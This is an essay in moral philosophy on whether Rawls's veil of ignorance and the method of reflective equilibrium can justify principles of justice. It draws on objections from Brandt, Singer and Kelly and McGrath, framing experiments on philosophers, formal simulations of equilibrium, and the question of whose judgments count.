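Suppose, for illustration, that we can assign a probability to a principle's being correct, and that we start at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. We then find that the principle fits our judgments. If we think such a fit is four times as likely for a correct principle as for an incorrect one, we multiply the odds by 4. How much the veil adds to this support depends on how we arrived at its description.

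| Evidence so far | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |
| Fit with our judgments | 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Fit, and an independently grounded veil argument | a further 3 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Fit, and a veil tuned to yield the principle | a further 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

The parties behind the tuned veil would have chosen the principle whether or not it was correct, so their choice doesn't change the odds that it is. An independently grounded description could have led to a rival principle, which might have divided the odds by 3 and reduced the probability from 0.5 to 0.25. If the judgments that support the veil partly overlap with those the principle fits, the parties' choice of the principle should multiply the odds by a factor between 1 and 3. A factor of 1.5, for instance, raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.6.

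The method of reflective equilibrium does not require this model, because people can use the method without assigning probabilities to moral principles. Constructivists have a further reason for caution, because for them the parties' choice is more than evidence that a principle is correct.

### Is the ideal of the person independent?

Some claims in Rawls's theory of the person are more independent of his egalitarian convictions than others. Daniels notes that Rawls treats one part of the theory as straightforwardly empirical, namely that human beings, except in pathological cases, can form a conception of the good and develop a sense of justice. Rawls calls this capacity a range property, meaning that everyone who has it to the required degree has it equally, as all the points inside a circle are equally inside it. He infers that it is a relevant basis for regarding people as equals. An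 aristocrat could accept the empirical claim but reject the inference, holding that people with a finer sense of justice should count for more. So Rawls needs moral judgments to support his ideal of the person, and we have to ask which ones.

A woman might believe that doctors need their patients' consent, that adults may change their religion, and that a judge and a cleaner should have one vote each, without having any view about how to divide wealth. These beliefs give her reason to think of people as free and equal. If that ideal leads her to the veil, and the veil leads her to the difference principle, her argument satisfies the constraint because it does not depend on her judgments about wealth.

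The argument is less independent when it leads to Rawls's principle of equal basic liberties, because her beliefs about religion and voting already support that principle directly. If those beliefs also support the ideal of free and equal persons, then arguing from the ideal, through the veil, to equal liberty counts them twice. Her belief about patients' consent may still add some new support, though perhaps not much.

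The ideal she has reached this way may be too weak to select the difference principle. Like Dworkin's right to equal concern and respect, it is compatible with Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances. Rawls could strengthen the ideal by adding that nobody deserves the higher income their talents could bring. That claim would help him against his rivals, but it is close to a judgment about distribution, and some people accept it because they already object to large differences in income.

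Daniels has related doubts. Rawls thinks that the philosophy of mind and general social theory do not settle even what makes someone the same person over time, so we have to choose a criterion partly by how well it coheres with the rest of our moral theory. Daniels acknowledges that this raises questions about the independence constraint. He also suggests that Rawls's theory of the person is an ideal and not an idealisation. An idealisation simplifies the facts, as when a physicist ignores friction, and further observation can show that it leaves out too much. An ideal of the person is a view of how we should regard people, so psychology alone can't confirm it.

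General social theory is better placed to provide independent support. We use it to ask whether people could live by a set of principles, and Daniels presumes that it does not depend on our considered judgments. But he leaves open how many sets of principles this test rules out, and he says he is assessing the structure of Rawls's argument, not its soundness. That structure allows for independent support, but how much Rawls gets seems to depend on the principle, and for the difference principle it looks modest.

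### Objections to the constraint

It is unclear what it means for judgments to "constrain" principles. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* considers two possibilities. On the first, all of a person's considered judgments constrain her principles, because in equilibrium the principles are supposed to yield all of them. No judgments would then be left to support the background theories independently. On the second, a judgment constrains a principle only if the person once revised the principle because of it. Independence would then depend on the order in which she happened to think of things. Daniels admits that his formulation is inadequate without an account of "interesting" and "nontrivial", because it has trivial logical counterexamples.

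A better question may be what she would still believe if she gave up a particular judgment. If she stopped objecting to large differences in income, would she still think of people as free and equal? If so, her ideal doesn't depend on that judgment, whichever she formed first. People may be unsure how to answer such questions about themselves, but the questions at least address whether one belief depends on the other.

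D. W. Haslett argued in 1987 that we can satisfy the constraint only by a trick: we leave some considered judgments out while seeking narrow equilibrium so that we can bring them in later as apparently fresh support. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, replies that the constraint, which is meant to prevent double-counting, does not permit this. If a judgment bears on the principles, we have to use it in seeking narrow equilibrium, and we must then support the background theories some other way or leave them unsupported.

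Knight's reply answers the charge of trickery, but it makes the constraint harder to satisfy. Principles of justice cover so much that many moral judgments that might support a theory of the person also bear on them. But Daniels's own wording requires only that *portions* of the two groups be disjoint. If some judgments belong to both groups, the veil can still add support, but less than it would if none did.

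Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is superfluous because someone who invented her background beliefs to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method of reflective equilibrium. This is true of deliberate invention, but people can also reason in a circle without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Daniels has a more serious problem in mind, that a principle may fit our judgments only by accident.

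Suppose the unjust inequalities a man has thought about are slavery, legal segregation and the denial of votes to women. He concludes that inequalities are unjust only when the law imposes them. His principle fits all his cases, but perhaps only because he hasn't considered any others. There are two ways to find out:

- He can look at more cases, as DePaul recommends. He might imagine a town where no law mentions caste but every employer refuses to hire members of one caste. If he thinks this is unjust too, he has to change the principle.
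- He can ask, as Daniels recommends, whether any plausible theory of what justice is for would make it matter so much whether a law or a custom keeps people down. Scientists do something similar when they distinguish a law of nature from a coincidence by its connections with other theories.

Margaret Holmgren's work suggests combining more cases with background theories, which seems sensible. More cases help only if we can judge them with some confidence. Most of us can judge the case of the town's employers that way. But when the choice is between the difference principle and a guaranteed minimum, each side's examples tend to convince only people who already agree, so we need the background theories as well.

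### Is the wide method empty?

Wide reflective equilibrium can take in almost any argument. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* observes that if we include theories relevant to morality, we should also include the theories relevant to those, and so on, until Daniels has "smuggled all the rest of philosophy into the reflective mix". Joseph Raz concluded in 1982 that the method returns us to ordinary philosophical argument about the merits of different theories, and so is not a method in moral philosophy. Peter Singer calls the wide method "close to vacuous". He had argued that many considered judgments are emotional responses inherited from our evolutionary past. A defender of the wide method can accept this argument as one more background theory and keep using the method, even if a critic meant the argument as an objection to it.

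Scanlon, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, grants that the charge of emptiness is "largely correct". Reflective equilibrium does allow apparently rival methods of justification to be considered within it. But he thinks it still rules out deciding in advance that some class of judgments or principles is already justified on another basis, and it rules out excluding any class of considered judgments. The encyclopedia adds that several philosophers have defended methods that conflict with these rules. Hare, for instance, tried to justify moral views from the logic of moral language, without reflective equilibrium.

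Scanlon's reply shows that the method has some content, though not enough to settle disputes about the veil. Under his rules, Rawls cannot treat the conditions of fair choice as justified in advance, and a critic cannot dismiss them merely because they are more abstract than our verdict on slavery. But the method does not determine how much weight the conditions deserve. A utilitarian can consider everything Rawls says about free and equal persons and still prefer Harsanyi's equal chances without breaking any rule of wide reflective equilibrium. To answer him, Rawls needs a better argument about what it means to treat people as equals.

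## Are considered judgments good enough to carry the weight?

Every defence of the veil so far has started from considered judgments, whether verdicts on slavery, conditions on fair choosing or an ideal of free and equal persons. If those judgments are unreliable, so are the arguments that start from them. Several philosophers think nobody has shown that these judgments deserve our trust, and experiments on professional philosophers suggest that some of them change depending on how a question is presented.

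### Confidence and evidence

Richard Brandt made the basic objection in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Reflective equilibrium starts from moral judgments that people hold with confidence, but how strongly someone believes something is a fact about that person. Brandt complains that "no reason has been offered" for thinking that a person's confidence in a moral belief corresponds to its credibility (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We could make our confident judgments perfectly coherent and still be wrong.

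When we trust our eyes, we usually have a reason to think our confidence is connected with the truth. If I am confident that there is a tree outside my window, light from the tree has probably reached me, and anyone who doubts it can go and touch the trunk. Nobody has an equally good account of how moral confidence is connected with moral truth. Constructivists may deny that there is a separate moral truth for our judgments to match, but they still have to explain why they build their theory from these judgments and not from others.

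Hare and Singer add that we would probably feel confident even if we were wrong. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare warns that our intuitions may be prejudices left by our upbringing. In a 1974 article on Henry Sidgwick, Singer suggests that many of these intuitions may come from religions we have abandoned, warped views about sex, and customs that once helped a group survive.

In section 34 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls discusses Thomas Aquinas's argument that heretics deserved death. Aquinas reasoned that corrupting the faith, which is the life of the soul, is worse than counterfeiting money, for which rulers already executed people. He was learned and confident, and he had no obvious personal stake in the matter. We might say he was badly informed about what happens to heretics' souls, but he would say the same of us. So his judgment seems to meet Rawls's conditions about as well as our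 own conviction that religious persecution is unjust.

Requiring confidence can even make matters worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with far-right commitments who is also somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, though unsure about both. If he discards his hesitant judgments at the start, he loses the ones that might have corrected the rest.

### The man who thinks he must kill at random

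In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath press the objection with the case of a man who judges that we are morally required to kill people at random from time to time. He is calm, knows what killing involves and gains nothing from it. He finds principles that fit this judgment and his others, and listens to the arguments against them without changing his mind. He is in reflective equilibrium, but hardly anyone would say that his belief is reasonable.

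Kelly and McGrath's example is meant to show that following the method correctly is not enough to make someone's moral beliefs reasonable. We could exclude the man in their example by allowing only judgments that are already justified into the process. But then something other than reflective equilibrium would have justified those judgments, and we would want to know what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method refuse to add this restriction because they think we should decide what counts as justified during the process, when we can consider all the relevant theories.

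Scanlon replies to this kind of objection in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). He thinks the justification comes from the process of identifying our considered judgments, learning more about them, and perhaps changing them as we look for principles that would account for them. Aquinas, for instance, could have asked whether a faith that people profess out of fear is worth anything to them, and whether he would accept the same argument from a ruler who thought Christians were the heretics. If his judgment had survived such questions, he would have had more reason to trust it than at the start.

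This is a good answer to Brandt if he is attacking narrow equilibrium, in which people hardly revise anything. It is less effective against Kelly and McGrath, whose example is a man who has already been through the process. Knight compares such a man to a scientist so committed to creationism that his findings are unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure. We blame the scientist, not the procedure. But Knight thereby concedes that the procedure does not guarantee reasonable beliefs. Scanlon also concedes this, saying that we can accept that someone has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that he is justified in believing the result.

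Kelly and McGrath's argument also relies on a considered judgment. We agree that the man in their example is unreasonable because we are more confident that random killing is wrong than we are in any theory of justification. Someone who gave that confidence no weight could not use the example.

The appeal to process has a more serious limitation, which is that we rely on some judgments to revise others. If our mistakes are unrelated, comparing judgments will expose many of them, because a mistaken judgment will tend to conflict with sound ones. But Aquinas learned about heresy, salvation and the duties of rulers from the same tradition, so his judgments on these subjects supported one another. To find mistakes that have a common cause, we need evidence about where our judgments come from and what affects them.

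### How order and wording affect philosophers

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, and Fiery Cushman, a psychologist, looked for evidence of this kind. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects. All the participants judged two cases in which someone can save five people from a runaway boxcar by killing one person, and the researchers varied which case came first. There were three cases altogether:

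- In Switch, she diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person.
- In Push, she pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it.
- In Drop, she pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

Everyone judged Switch and one of the other two, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

The participants then considered a disease expected to kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", but the two descriptions were equivalent. The table gives the main results. For the programmes, it uses only the scenario each participant saw first.

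| Judgment | Who judged | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally good or bad | All participants | 24% (Switch first) | 45% (Push first) |
| Drop and Switch are equally good or bad | All participants | 46% (Switch first) | 70% (Drop first) |
| Switch and the other case are equally good or bad | Professors specialising in ethics | 26% (Switch first) | 56% (Switch second) |
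| The risky programme is better | Philosophers | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| The risky programme is better | Non-philosophers | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no reliable difference between philosophers and non-philosophers in the size of these effects. They also asked half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took up to twice as long, but order and wording affected them just as much. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it. The ethics professors' shift looks especially large, but only 99 of them were in that comparison, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be due to chance.

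The participants may have been rational if, as the psychologist David Mandel suggests, people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". The safe programme would then be better under the first wording and worse under the second. But in that case the same wording should have had the same effect wherever it came in the questionnaire. Instead, people who had already answered a question with the opposite wording gave answers closer to their earlier ones.

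On his blog, Schwitzgebel (2015) answers critics who raised other doubts about an earlier study by the same researchers. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that someone may learn from the first case and reasonably judge the second differently. They add that order also affects perception, yet we still trust perception. Schwitzgebel doubts that experts learned anything from cases they had known for years, but he agrees that what matters is how large and common such effects are. Regina Rini finds it strange that philosophers did not repeat answers they had given many times. She suspects that some had no settled view, which would do little harm if they also built no theories on their reactions. Schwitzgebel replies that philosophers who claimed a stable view were affected too, though Rini doubts that they all meant the same thing by "stable".

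Later results are slightly more favourable to philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man on a pier can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will draw it towards a fisherman. Describing the result as killing the fisherman rather than saving the swimmers significantly changed laypeople's judgments but not philosophers'. A version of the disease problem affected both groups, and across all five scenarios the philosophers' advantage was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophical training reduces. Framing effects in general seem to be real. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, contrasts them with priming effects, supposed influences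 of subtle cues on behaviour, many of which other researchers failed to reproduce.

The average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of Push changed by only 0.3. The order apparently affected people most when they were least sure what to think, whereas Rawls's fixed points are firm judgments about slavery and persecution. It would be surprising if putting a question about slavery second made anyone approve of slavery. But a stable judgment can still be wrong, as Aquinas's example shows, so Brandt's objection applies even to judgments that the experiments don't call into question. The experiments are most worrying for questions on which people have no firm view, and Rawls thinks the distribution of wealth is one of them.

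Rawls also relies on general judgments, such as those about the conditions of fair choice, and the evidence about these is mixed. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch before Push accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. The doctrine holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this result in 2015, but they did find that philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face depended on whether they had seen Push or Drop.

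### Using evidence about bias

Folke Tersman, who defends reflective equilibrium, thinks that findings like these can become part of the method. We can define considered judgments more narrowly, to exclude those we know to be distorted. Or we can include them and then revise them, using psychology as one more background theory. Someone who knows about framing effects might describe every policy in terms of both lives saved and deaths, and distrust any preference that changes with the wording.

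This is the right policy, but it may be hard to carry out. Many of the philosophers in the 2015 study already knew about framing effects, and that knowledge does not seem to have protected them. A person can also correct only for biases that someone has discovered. This limits how much confidence a person should have in an equilibrium, but it would be unreasonable to reject the method for that reason, since scientists cannot correct for undiscovered errors either.

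Singer draws a more radical conclusion in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). His argument uses a 2001 finding by Joshua Greene and colleagues that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man off a footbridge than when they considered diverting a trolley.

1. People object more strongly to pushing because our ancestors had long experience of killing at close quarters and none of killing by pulling levers.
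2. Whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago does not matter morally.
3. So the difference in our reactions gives us no reason to think that pushing is worse.

He concludes that reflective equilibrium is wrong to give considered judgments such a central place.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ratings suggest that the first step is at best part of the explanation. Drop involves a lever and no physical contact, yet participants rated it 4.5 on average, halfway between Push at 5.3 and Switch at 3.7. Contact may explain the difference between Push and Drop. But Drop and Switch both involve levers, so something else must explain why people thought Drop worse. One possibility is that in Drop the victim's body stops the boxcar, and many philosophers think whether one uses a person in this way does matter morally.

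The second step is also a moral judgment. It is very plausible, but Singer can't keep it while rejecting considered judgments in general. He recognises something like this difficulty, and replies that some judgments, such as that five deaths are worse than one, do not seem to be products of our evolutionary history in the same way. That may be so, but he is then telling us which considered judgments to trust, and Tersman can agree that we should ask which ones to trust.

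Brandt and Hare also have to rely on judgments. Brandt asks what moral code people would support if they had vividly and repeatedly confronted all the relevant facts, a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. But we have to judge that the code such people would support has some authority over us. Hare starts from the logic of words such as "ought" and argues that anyone who uses them properly must give equal weight to everyone's preferences. He relies on judgments about what the words mean, and someone could accept his account of the words and still ask whether to live by it.

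If every method depends on considered judgments, Brandt's doubt may apply to every method, so this dependence does not show that the judgments are credible. But a critic who relies on some judgments himself needs a reason to distrust the others. Self-interest is one of the best reasons for distrust, and the veil is supposed to remove it.

### Can the veil correct the judgments it depends on?

On one reading, the veil is a way to make better moral judgments. We use it to decide whether a tax or a school system is just, then treat the answer as a considered judgment and look for principles that fit it.

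Rawls already excludes judgments from people who stand to gain or lose, so the veil adds most on questions where everyone has a stake. A woman with no child in a segregated school system can judge it without a personal stake, but everyone has some income and pays or avoids some taxes. If we applied Rawls's condition strictly, hardly anyone could make a considered judgment about how a society should distribute its wealth. The veil gives people with a stake a way to reason about the question. It can also change their minds, as it did when older people in the ventilator study became more willing to give priority to the young.

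Using the veil of ignorance to correct our judgments requires much less than the rest of Rawls's theory does. We don't need to reach an agreement, follow maximin or imagine that we are self-interested. We can ask directly what is just, much as Adam Smith asked what an impartial spectator would approve of. So even if the veil improves our judgments, this does not show that we should accept whatever Rawls's parties would choose.

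Hiding someone's place in society also doesn't remove biases that have nothing to do with it. Framing is one such bias. In the disease problem, a chooser with an equal chance of being any of the 800 people has a one-in-four chance of surviving under either programme. If she works this out, she will see that the words "saved" and "die" give her no reason to prefer one programme. But the correction comes from arithmetic, which she could have done without the veil. In other cases the veil may make framing effects worse, because it turns a question about distribution into a question about risk, and wording has a large effect on choices about risk. In the earlier example, scheme A gives three groups 40, 45 and 50, and scheme B gives them 30, 60 and 90. We can say that moving from A to B takes 10 from the worst-off group, or that it gives the other two groups 15 and 40 more. Both descriptions are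 true, and either could sway a chooser who doesn't know her group.

The veil also does little to correct ideology. Suppose that almost everyone in a country, including most women, believes that women are happier without property or careers. A chooser there doesn't know whether she is a woman, so she wants to protect women's interests. But she may use general facts about psychology, and she thinks the belief about women's happiness is one of them. She could sincerely conclude that women should not own property. To correct her, we need evidence about women's lives, and perhaps an explanation of who benefits from the belief and how it spread.

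Cultural assumptions can affect how we describe the choice itself. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that Rawls's primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Wealth and personal liberty help people pursue individual plans, but they do less for someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of community. If a person assumes the parties want more wealth because everyone around him wants it, imagining that he doesn't know his own income won't reveal that assumption to him.

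Kelly and McGrath's man is not biased in his own favour either. Parties behind the veil would surely reject a duty to kill at random, because they might be the next victims. But he could answer that the duty was never meant to benefit anyone, and that we should not decide what morality requires by asking what is good for the choosers. The veil gives him a reason to change his mind only if he already thinks that principles should be acceptable to the people they affect.

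Correcting our judgments with a device that we accept because of our judgments need not be circular. Someone with poor eyesight can use his eyes to choose a pair of glasses and then use the glasses to see that he had misread a sign, because his eyesight is good enough for some tasks and he can check the result. In the same way, a landlord who is unsure of his views about rent may be quite sure that judges should not try their own cases. He has independent evidence for that, since he has often seen people exaggerate the merits of their own side. So he can use the veil to reconsider his views about rent without arguing in a circle.

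The reasoning does become circular when people disagree about whether a fact is a source of bias or a relevant reason. The veil hides a person's religion as well as their wealth, but Aquinas would not have accepted the comparison. He thought that his faith was true and that people's salvation depended on it, so he would have regarded a choice made in ignorance of it as badly informed. We can't answer him by saying that parties who didn't know their religion would choose toleration, because he would deny that they should lack that knowledge. We have to argue either that he has less reason for certainty than he thinks, or that even a true religion gives a ruler no right to impose it.

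## If people's judgments differ, whose count?

Behind the veil, whatever convinces one of the parties convinces them all. Real people may start from different considered judgments, so even in reflective equilibrium they may describe the original position differently or reject what the parties would choose. Rawls noticed this and set it aside. He allows in *A Theory of Justice* that even one person may be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and that the principles she reaches may depend on her initial judgments or the course of her reflection. But he assumes that people in equilibrium hold roughly the same principles, or divide along a few lines corresponding to the traditional doctrines he discusses. *Rawls’ Methodological Blueprint* quotes him as saying that, for the purposes of *A Theory of Justice*, "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count".

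### Does it matter where people start?

Whether Rawls may take convergence for granted depends partly on how the method works, and philosophers have begun to study this with computer simulations. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a list of sentences, together with their negations and the logical relations between them. A person's commitments, *C*, are the sentences she accepts. Her theory, *T*, is a consistent set of principles from the same list, and *C*₀ stands for the commitments she began with. The model scores a combination of commitments and theory by three standards:

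- **Account** is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments.
- **Systematicity** is how few principles the theory needs for the number of sentences it implies.
- **Faithfulness** is how far she has kept her initial commitments. She loses nothing by adding new ones.

Each standard has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. With the weights that Beisbart and his co-authors use in their main examples, the total score is:

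*Z*(*C*, *T* | *C*₀) = 0.35 × account(*C*, *T*) + 0.55 × systematicity(*T*) + 0.10 × faithfulness(*C* | *C*₀)

The score on each standard is 1 − *x*², where *x* measures how far she falls short of it. For faithfulness, *x* is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences on the list (not counting negations). For account, each commitment that her theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as one fault, and each implication she hasn't yet accepted counts as 0.3 of a fault. For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles after the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.

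She first chooses the theory that scores best with her present commitments. Then she keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that score best with it. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls, and the list is finite, so she always reaches a stopping point.

One of their examples has seven sentences. Two are rival principles, which I will label P and Q, and five are judgments. P implies judgments 1, 2 and 3 and the denial of 4. Q implies judgments 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 2. We might think of P as the difference principle, Q as the principle of maximising average income above a guaranteed minimum, and judgment 3 as the conviction that slavery is unjust. A woman begins by accepting all five judgments and neither principle. The formulas give her these scores:

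| Step | What she does | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts Q and judgment 1 as her principles | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Reverses judgment 2 and accepts whatever else her theory implies | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| 3 | Stops treating judgment 1 as a principle | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| 4 | Gives up judgment 1 altogether | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

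She ends with Q. But at step 1, P and judgment 5 would have scored exactly as well as Q and judgment 1, and the program breaks such ties at random. If it had chosen the other pair, she would have reversed judgment 4, given up judgment 5, and finished with P and the same total of 0.992. The same initial judgments can therefore lead one person to either of two rival principles, and the method's own standards favour neither. Different initial judgments can also lead to the same principle. Beisbart and his co-authors try three other sets of initial commitments on the same seven sentences, and all three lead to P.

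Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on how much weight a person gives to faithfulness. In the example, the woman would have kept judgment 1 at step 4 if she had given faithfulness more than a third of the weight she gave to account. Two people with the same initial judgments may therefore reach different conclusions because one of them is more reluctant to change her mind.

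The model usually reaches the best state available to a single person. In 500 simulations with random initial commitments, 95 per cent ended at the highest possible score, and in 75 per cent of those the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When the researchers varied the weights instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent. These results do not show whether different people would agree.

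Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, addresses that question with simulations of a formal model. He finds that agreement increases, though not everyone reaches the same result. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view, but not just any view. In a model like the one above, agreement may increase partly because systematicity counts for so much that people who start with different judgments end up accepting the same few simple theories. Such agreement would support a theory of justice only if we had some reason to think that simple theories are more likely to be correct.

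Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are less encouraging. They simulate ten people who consider cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the proportion of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. When someone's principle conflicts with her intuition about a case, she can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the central case or change the tolerance.

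When the ten began with different principles, they ended in close to ten different equilibria on average. They converged much more when they all began with the same principle, but even people who also had the same intuitions and considered the cases in the same order sometimes diverged. One might ignore an intuition where another changed her principle, and each choice limited what they could do later. Having more intuitions increased the divergence because it gave them more of these choices to make.

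Neither model includes much of what makes people agree or disagree about justice. Both are closer to narrow than to wide equilibrium. Beisbart and his co-authors treat all commitments as equally firm, so a conviction that slavery is unjust counts for no more than a hunch about tax rates. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, people never reconsider a case once they have classified it, and they never talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who exchanged information would agree sooner and more reliably. They mention courts, where judges have to rule consistently with earlier decisions instead of starting from their own intuitions. The simulations therefore don't show that real people cannot agree, but they count against assuming that people will agree simply because each follows the method well.

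### Competent judges and "you and me"

In his 1951 article, Rawls proposed limiting disagreement by relying on the judgments of competent judges. A competent judge need only have at least average intelligence, know what an average intelligent person could be expected to know, consider reasons on both sides, and be able to sympathetically imagine the interests at stake. Rawls rules out defining competence by a person's verdicts, since we could then produce agreement by disqualifying anyone who disagreed. He also wants people to make these judgments without consciously applying a principle, so that the judgments can be used to test principles.

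This answer is attractive because it excludes ignorant and careless judgments without favouring any theory of justice. But people who meet the qualifications may still disagree. Aquinas, who thought heretics deserved death, seems to meet nearly all of them. We could say that he lacked sympathy with the heretics' interests, but he believed that everyone's greatest interest, including theirs, was salvation. If we tighten the qualifications until he fails them, we seem to be choosing judges for their verdicts.

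Relying on competent judges would also change whom the original position is addressed to. If its restrictions rested on the judgments of competent people, everyone else would have to accept those restrictions out of deference. A man who saw nothing wrong with letting the rich choose principles that favour the rich would have to defer to the competent judges, even though he might not agree that they judge better than he does.

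In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls keeps similar conditions on judgments but asks each reader to supply her own judgments. He later calls this the point of view of "you and me". The reason is that nobody can be persuaded by judgments she doesn't share. If a reader thinks the conditions of fair choice are unreasonable, telling her that Rawls disagrees won't persuade her.

The philosopher Annette Baier found this unsatisfactory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as unwilling to look for a theory that fits all her own judgments while accepting that other people's will probably require a different one. Her complaint is especially strong when the subject is justice, because a government that adopted the difference principle would tax people who had never read Rawls. They could reasonably ask why an equilibrium between him and his readers should matter to them.

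On this answer, the original position is meant for everyone, since anyone may become a reader, but it has force only for those who find its conditions reasonable. The parties' unanimity can't persuade a reader who objects to hiding some fact from them, because that reader disagrees with how the original position is described, and the description is fixed before the parties choose anything.

### Citizens of a democratic society

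According to *Rawls’ Methodological Blueprint*, Rawls always sought wider agreement than this. Even in 1971 he appealed to conditions that people "widely recognise" as fitting for the choice of principles, and admitted that the original position would fail if people neither recognised these conditions nor could come to recognise them. He later made this aim explicit with the idea of full reflective equilibrium, in which every citizen reaches a wide equilibrium on the same conception of justice.

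Besch, in *Patterns of Justification*, argues that the "you and me" of Rawls's later writings refers to all actual reasonable citizens, and that their judgments count equally. On his reading, a conception of justice is reasonable only if each of these citizens can accept it in reflective equilibrium. He bases this on a demanding idea of equal respect, in which a state that treats its citizens as equals gives them both equal rights and equal authority over whether the principles behind those rights are justified.

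Citizens need not agree about the rest of morality. Rawls hopes for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral and religious doctrines support the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic might support liberty of conscience because she thinks faith has value only if people adopt it freely. A Kantian might support it because it respects people's autonomy, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Each has fitted the principle into a different wide equilibrium, so they can agree on it without giving up their doctrines.

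The main difficulty is the word "reasonable". As Besch reads Rawls, reasonable citizens must at least not be committed to rejecting the most important liberal political values. A thoughtful and decent person who believes that the state should promote the true religion may not qualify. If she did, her disagreement could prevent any liberal conception, including Rawls's own, from passing the test. In 1951 Rawls would not define competent judges by their verdicts, but his later test seems to define reasonable citizens in a similar way, by the political values they reject.

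The similarity has limits, because a citizen can accept the central liberal values and still reject the difference principle, and her judgment then counts as much as anyone's. Rawls's own theory could therefore fail the test. Full equilibrium on the difference principle looks unlikely, since Rawls came to accept that reasonable liberals might prefer a guaranteed minimum. Full equilibrium on the basic liberties is more likely, partly because Rawls isn't seeking the agreement of people who reject them altogether.

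This answer also reverses what follows when a citizen cannot accept what the parties in the original position would choose. In *A Theory of Justice*, on Besch's account, this shows that she is unreasonable or irrational. In the later writings, if reasonable citizens cannot accept the choice after reflection, that counts against the choice. The original position helps them work out what they already believe about fair terms of cooperation. It can do this for a socialist and a free-market liberal who both regard citizens as free and equal, but it gives no argument to a theocrat who does not.

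### Asking the public

Rawls never surveyed people about their judgments. Some philosophers have, and others have proposed ways of using the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies these proposals, along with Rawls's search for overlapping consensus, as forms of public reflective equilibrium.

Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services for them for a 2007 book on social disadvantage, and revised their theory in response. They had good reason to, since someone who has lived with insecure housing or a chronic illness may know about losses that would not occur to a philosopher. De-Shalit later suggested a less formal way to find people, by walking around different parts of a city and starting discussions with whoever he met.

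Wolff and de-Shalit treat the people they interview as fellow theorists. Alice Baderin objected in 2017 that this expects too much, because many people have no general political principles, or have conflicting ones. She proposes using only the public's judgments about particular cases. A philosopher who has defended a principle for years may have come to judge cases as the principle requires, so those judgments can no longer test it. People who have never heard of the principle can check it more independently. Rawls had a similar purpose in 1951 when he asked for judgments that did not come from applying a principle.

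In reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her principles and her own judgments to fit each other, but on Baderin's proposal the judgments belong to other people. Suppose most of the public thinks it is fair for children to inherit great wealth, and a philosopher does not. She can't revise the public's judgment. If she changes her theory to fit it, the theory will conflict with what she believes, and if she ignores it, she has gained nothing by asking. Baderin allows her to reject some public judgments, but thinks a philosopher who persistently refuses to adapt her theory is not seriously engaged in the method. That seems right, but it leaves open which judgments she should reject.

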